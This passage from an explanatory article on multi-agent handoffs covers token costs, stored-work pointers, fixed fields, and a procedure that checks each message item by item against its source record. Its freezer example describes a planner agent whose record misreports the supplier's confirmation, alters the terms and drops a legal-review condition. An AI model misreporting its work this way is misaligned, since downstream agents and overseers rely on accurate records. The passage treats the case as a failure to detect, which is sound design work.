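The amount of inherited text grows quickly. Suppose each agent in a chain adds t tokens and passes everything on. The second agent inherits t tokens, the third 2t and so on, so a chain of n agents inherits a total of:

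t × n(n − 1) / 2

If each agent passes 10,000 tokens to every later agent, the agents in a chain of five receive 100,000 inherited tokens in total, and those in a chain of ten receive 450,000. Adding only the original request to each message uses fewer tokens, and in the mathematics pipelines this re-grounding recovered a median of 63% of the lost accuracy.

Even a receiver with the whole history has to work out which decisions still apply. In the coding runs that switched models partway through, a weaker model's history lowered a stronger receiver's success rate.

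### Passing a pointer to stored work

UT Austin's lecture slides *Sequential subagents* recommend handing over lasting documents instead of retelling a chat. In the freezer example, the planner could have sent the price with pointers to the supplier's price list and the company's purchasing rules.

A pointer to a file helps only if the receiver has a reason to follow it. "See purchasing_rules.pdf" gives the purchasing agent little reason to open the file. The sender can instead write "Legal must review the contract before anyone signs; see section 4 of purchasing_rules.pdf", which includes the condition and where to check it. The file can also change after the sender reads it, so a task may need a link to the version the sender read, to preserve the evidence for the sender's claim, and another to the latest version, for current information.

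Agents that use a shared store can see one another's findings without waiting for an orchestrator to forward them. Anthropic warns that these agents may duplicate work or keep replying to one another without making progress. It recommends a clear stopping rule, such as a time limit or a set number of rounds with no new findings.

Stored work also helps later senders. In the games with hidden rules, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 61% of the handoff loss when it could write each note from the full record instead of only the previous note. But stored files lack anything the agents didn't write down, which may include why they rejected an option.

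### Fixed fields for conditions and caveats

Fixed fields prompt the sender for information it might leave out of a summary. For a condition, the fields can name the stop, the prerequisite, the authority and the fallback. Researchers prevented every forbidden action by restoring these four fields to damaged messages. For a fact, useful fields include its source, whether anyone has verified it and who may see it. Correct audience lists almost eliminated leaks in the privacy tests.

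Builders use similar lists when they delegate. The UT Austin slides list an objective, an expected output, the tools to use and the limits of the task. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to say what a subagent should return, such as a summary or specific findings. Neither list includes caveats, so a builder who wants to know about doubts and failed checks has to ask for them.

A field's permitted values can also force an agent to enter something false. If a price can only be marked "confirmed" or "rejected", an agent that has not contacted the supplier has no accurate option unless the designer adds "not checked". A free-text field lets the agent report problems that the designer did not foresee.

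A developer also has to check where the extra information goes. In an example from OpenAI, the sender must supply a reason when it passes a case to an "escalation agent", and the framework gives this reason to the developer's function, which can log it. A developer who filters the history should make sure the next agent also receives the reason.

Longer forms use more tokens, and a weak model can lose facts while filling them in, as the small relay model did when it first converted a brief to JSON. A sender can also fill in every field incorrectly, as the planner's record shows.

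### Letting the receiver ask

If the receiver can question the sender, the first message does not have to cover everything, as the repair-manual test showed. Questioning takes extra computation, though. With the largest tables in that test, asking first used about eight times as many tokens as reading a compressed copy of the whole table.

The sender must also still be available. Anthropic distinguishes subagents, which stop after returning a result, from members of an agent team, which keep their context through many assignments. A team member can therefore explain an earlier decision from its own history. If the original sender has stopped, a replacement needs the source record, because an agent with only the handoff message can only reword it.

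Questions help only with gaps that the receiver notices, so a builder can make some checks mandatory. For example, the builder can require the purchasing agent to find the approval for itself before it signs a contract. This adds a step even when the message was correct.

### Checking the message against the source record

A builder can compare each message with the source record before the receiver acts on it. The following procedure measures fidelity item by item:

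1. An agent other than the sender lists the checkable items in the source record before seeing the message. It writes a question and a correct answer for each, including conditions, exceptions and relations between facts.
2. A separate reader, which sees only the message, answers the questions. It quotes the words it relied on and can reply "the message does not say".
3. Software compares dates, numbers and names. A model or a person compares answers whose wording may differ, such as "required" and "mandatory".
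4. The checker also works in the other direction, looking in the source record for support for every claim in the message. This catches invented claims that no question on the list covers.
5. The system blocks the message if it finds a difference without a recorded explanation. The sender then repairs the message from the source record, and the check runs again.

The questions must not give away the answers. A reader asked "Does the quote expire on 30 June?" may just say yes, so it is better to ask "What expiry date does the message give, if any?"

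Some differences have good explanations. A planner may leave out a phone number that the receiver does not need, or report a price that the supplier confirmed after the researcher wrote its note. In the second case, the record should contain the supplier's reply, because the planner's own claim is not enough to verify a message the planner wrote.

For the freezer purchase, the source record is the researcher's note and the message is the planner's JSON record. The check would produce these results:

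| Question | Source record | Answer from the message | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| What price does it give? | $40,000 | $40,000 | Match |
| Does the price include installation? | No | Yes | Alteration |
| Has the supplier confirmed the price? | No | Yes | Misreport |
| When does the quote expire? | 30 June | The message does not say | Omission |
| Must legal review come before signing? | Yes | No, it is only recommended | Weakening |

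Only one of the five answers matches, so the system blocks the message. The planner could replace it with this one:

```json
{
  "supplier": "Polar Works",
  "equipment_price_usd": 40000,
  "installation": "not_included",
  "price_check": "not_confirmed_by_supplier",
  "valid_until": "30 June",
  "blocked_action": "sign_order",
  "blocked_until": "legal_review_complete",
  "next_action": "request_legal_review"
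}
```

On 2 July, the purchasing agent can now see that the quote has expired and that it may not sign yet. The loop could run indefinitely if the planner kept producing faulty records. For such loops, Anthropic recommends a limit on attempts, after which the system asks a person or returns the best version with caveats. It also warns that a checker asked only whether the work is good will approve almost anything, so the list of questions gives the checker something definite to test.

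The procedure adds at least two model calls, one to write the list and one to answer the questions. In a long chain, a builder can reuse the list at every handoff but should still compare each message with the original record, because comparing it with the previous message would miss any error that the two share.

According to the online notes *Anthropic Context Engineering*, the coding tool Gemini CLI makes a second model call to verify its summary of a long session, while the other tools in the comparison write theirs once without checking. Claude Code's summary has nine sections, with room for all the user's messages and exact quotations.

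### What the item-by-item check misses

The check cannot find an omission if the missing item is not on the list. If the list writer overlooks the expiry date, the message can omit it and still match every answer. Having two models list items from the same record may catch more, but both can miss a detail whose importance becomes clear only later.

An error already in the source record will also pass the check. If the freezer costs $46,000 but the researcher misread the price list and recorded $40,000, the check confirms that the planner copied $40,000 correctly. It would even reject the correct price if the planner entered it without recording its source. Finding the error requires going back to the price list or asking the supplier.

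The reader can also make mistakes. It may answer "yes" to a question about legal review because companies often require it, even though the message omits that requirement, and this hides the omission. It may also misread a correct message and block it. A builder can check for both problems with two control tests. A reader given the full source record should answer every question correctly, and a reader given an empty message should answer "does not say" every time.

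These tests still require judgement, since even FaithDetector missed some unfaithful claims and raised false alarms. Builders could have a person review only the differences that affect payments, permissions or other actions that are hard to undo.

### Why the check needs evidence from outside the message

A reviewer that sees only the message has the same limit as a format check. The planner's record reads the same whether the researcher's note supports it or not, so a reviewer that rejects the record 80% of the time when it is false will also reject it 80% of the time when it is true. A more capable model or a longer review can change that rate, but it will change equally in both cases. The reviewer could notice a contradiction within the message, such as a block on signing next to an instruction to sign, and general knowledge might help it spot an implausible price. But to choose between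 two plausible accounts, it needs the researcher's note, the supplier's reply or other evidence from outside the message.

A test of the final outcome uses outside evidence but can still miss a bad handoff. If the purchasing agent had signed on 20 June, the quote would have been valid and the missing expiry date would have done no harm, but the same message would cause trouble two weeks later. An agent may also get the right result despite a bad handoff by checking the rules itself or, as in the privacy tests, by dropping a private fact along with its restriction.

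Checking only the handoffs can miss failures, because a receiver can ignore a perfect message. Cornelißen, citing Anthropic's article, reports a related problem in which each team improves its own part of a system and nobody measures the overall result. A builder therefore needs to test the message, the receiver's action and the final result separately to find where a failure began.

### Passing internal states instead of text

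Agents could also share activations, the numbers a model computes internally, without first turning them into words. Kim and colleagues suggest that this might reduce the overhead and delay of coordination, but they did not test it. Sharing activations might also convey signs of doubt that a written answer leaves out, as in the small experiment with a Qwen model.

To pass a model's internal numbers directly to another model, the builder needs access to the internals of both, and the receiving model must be able to use the numbers. Two copies of the same model share an internal format, but different models usually need a trained component to translate between their formats. The data-processing inequality still applies, so the numbers cannot add evidence that the sender's context lacks.

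People cannot read such a message to check whether it mentions the legal review. A builder could give the internal state to a separate copy of the receiving model and ask it the same five questions about the freezer, but would then depend on that model's answers. In some systems, developers already cannot read the summaries. The notes in *Anthropic Context Engineering* describe OpenAI's coding tool as keeping its condensed history encrypted on the company's servers, where a developer cannot compare it with the source record line by line.
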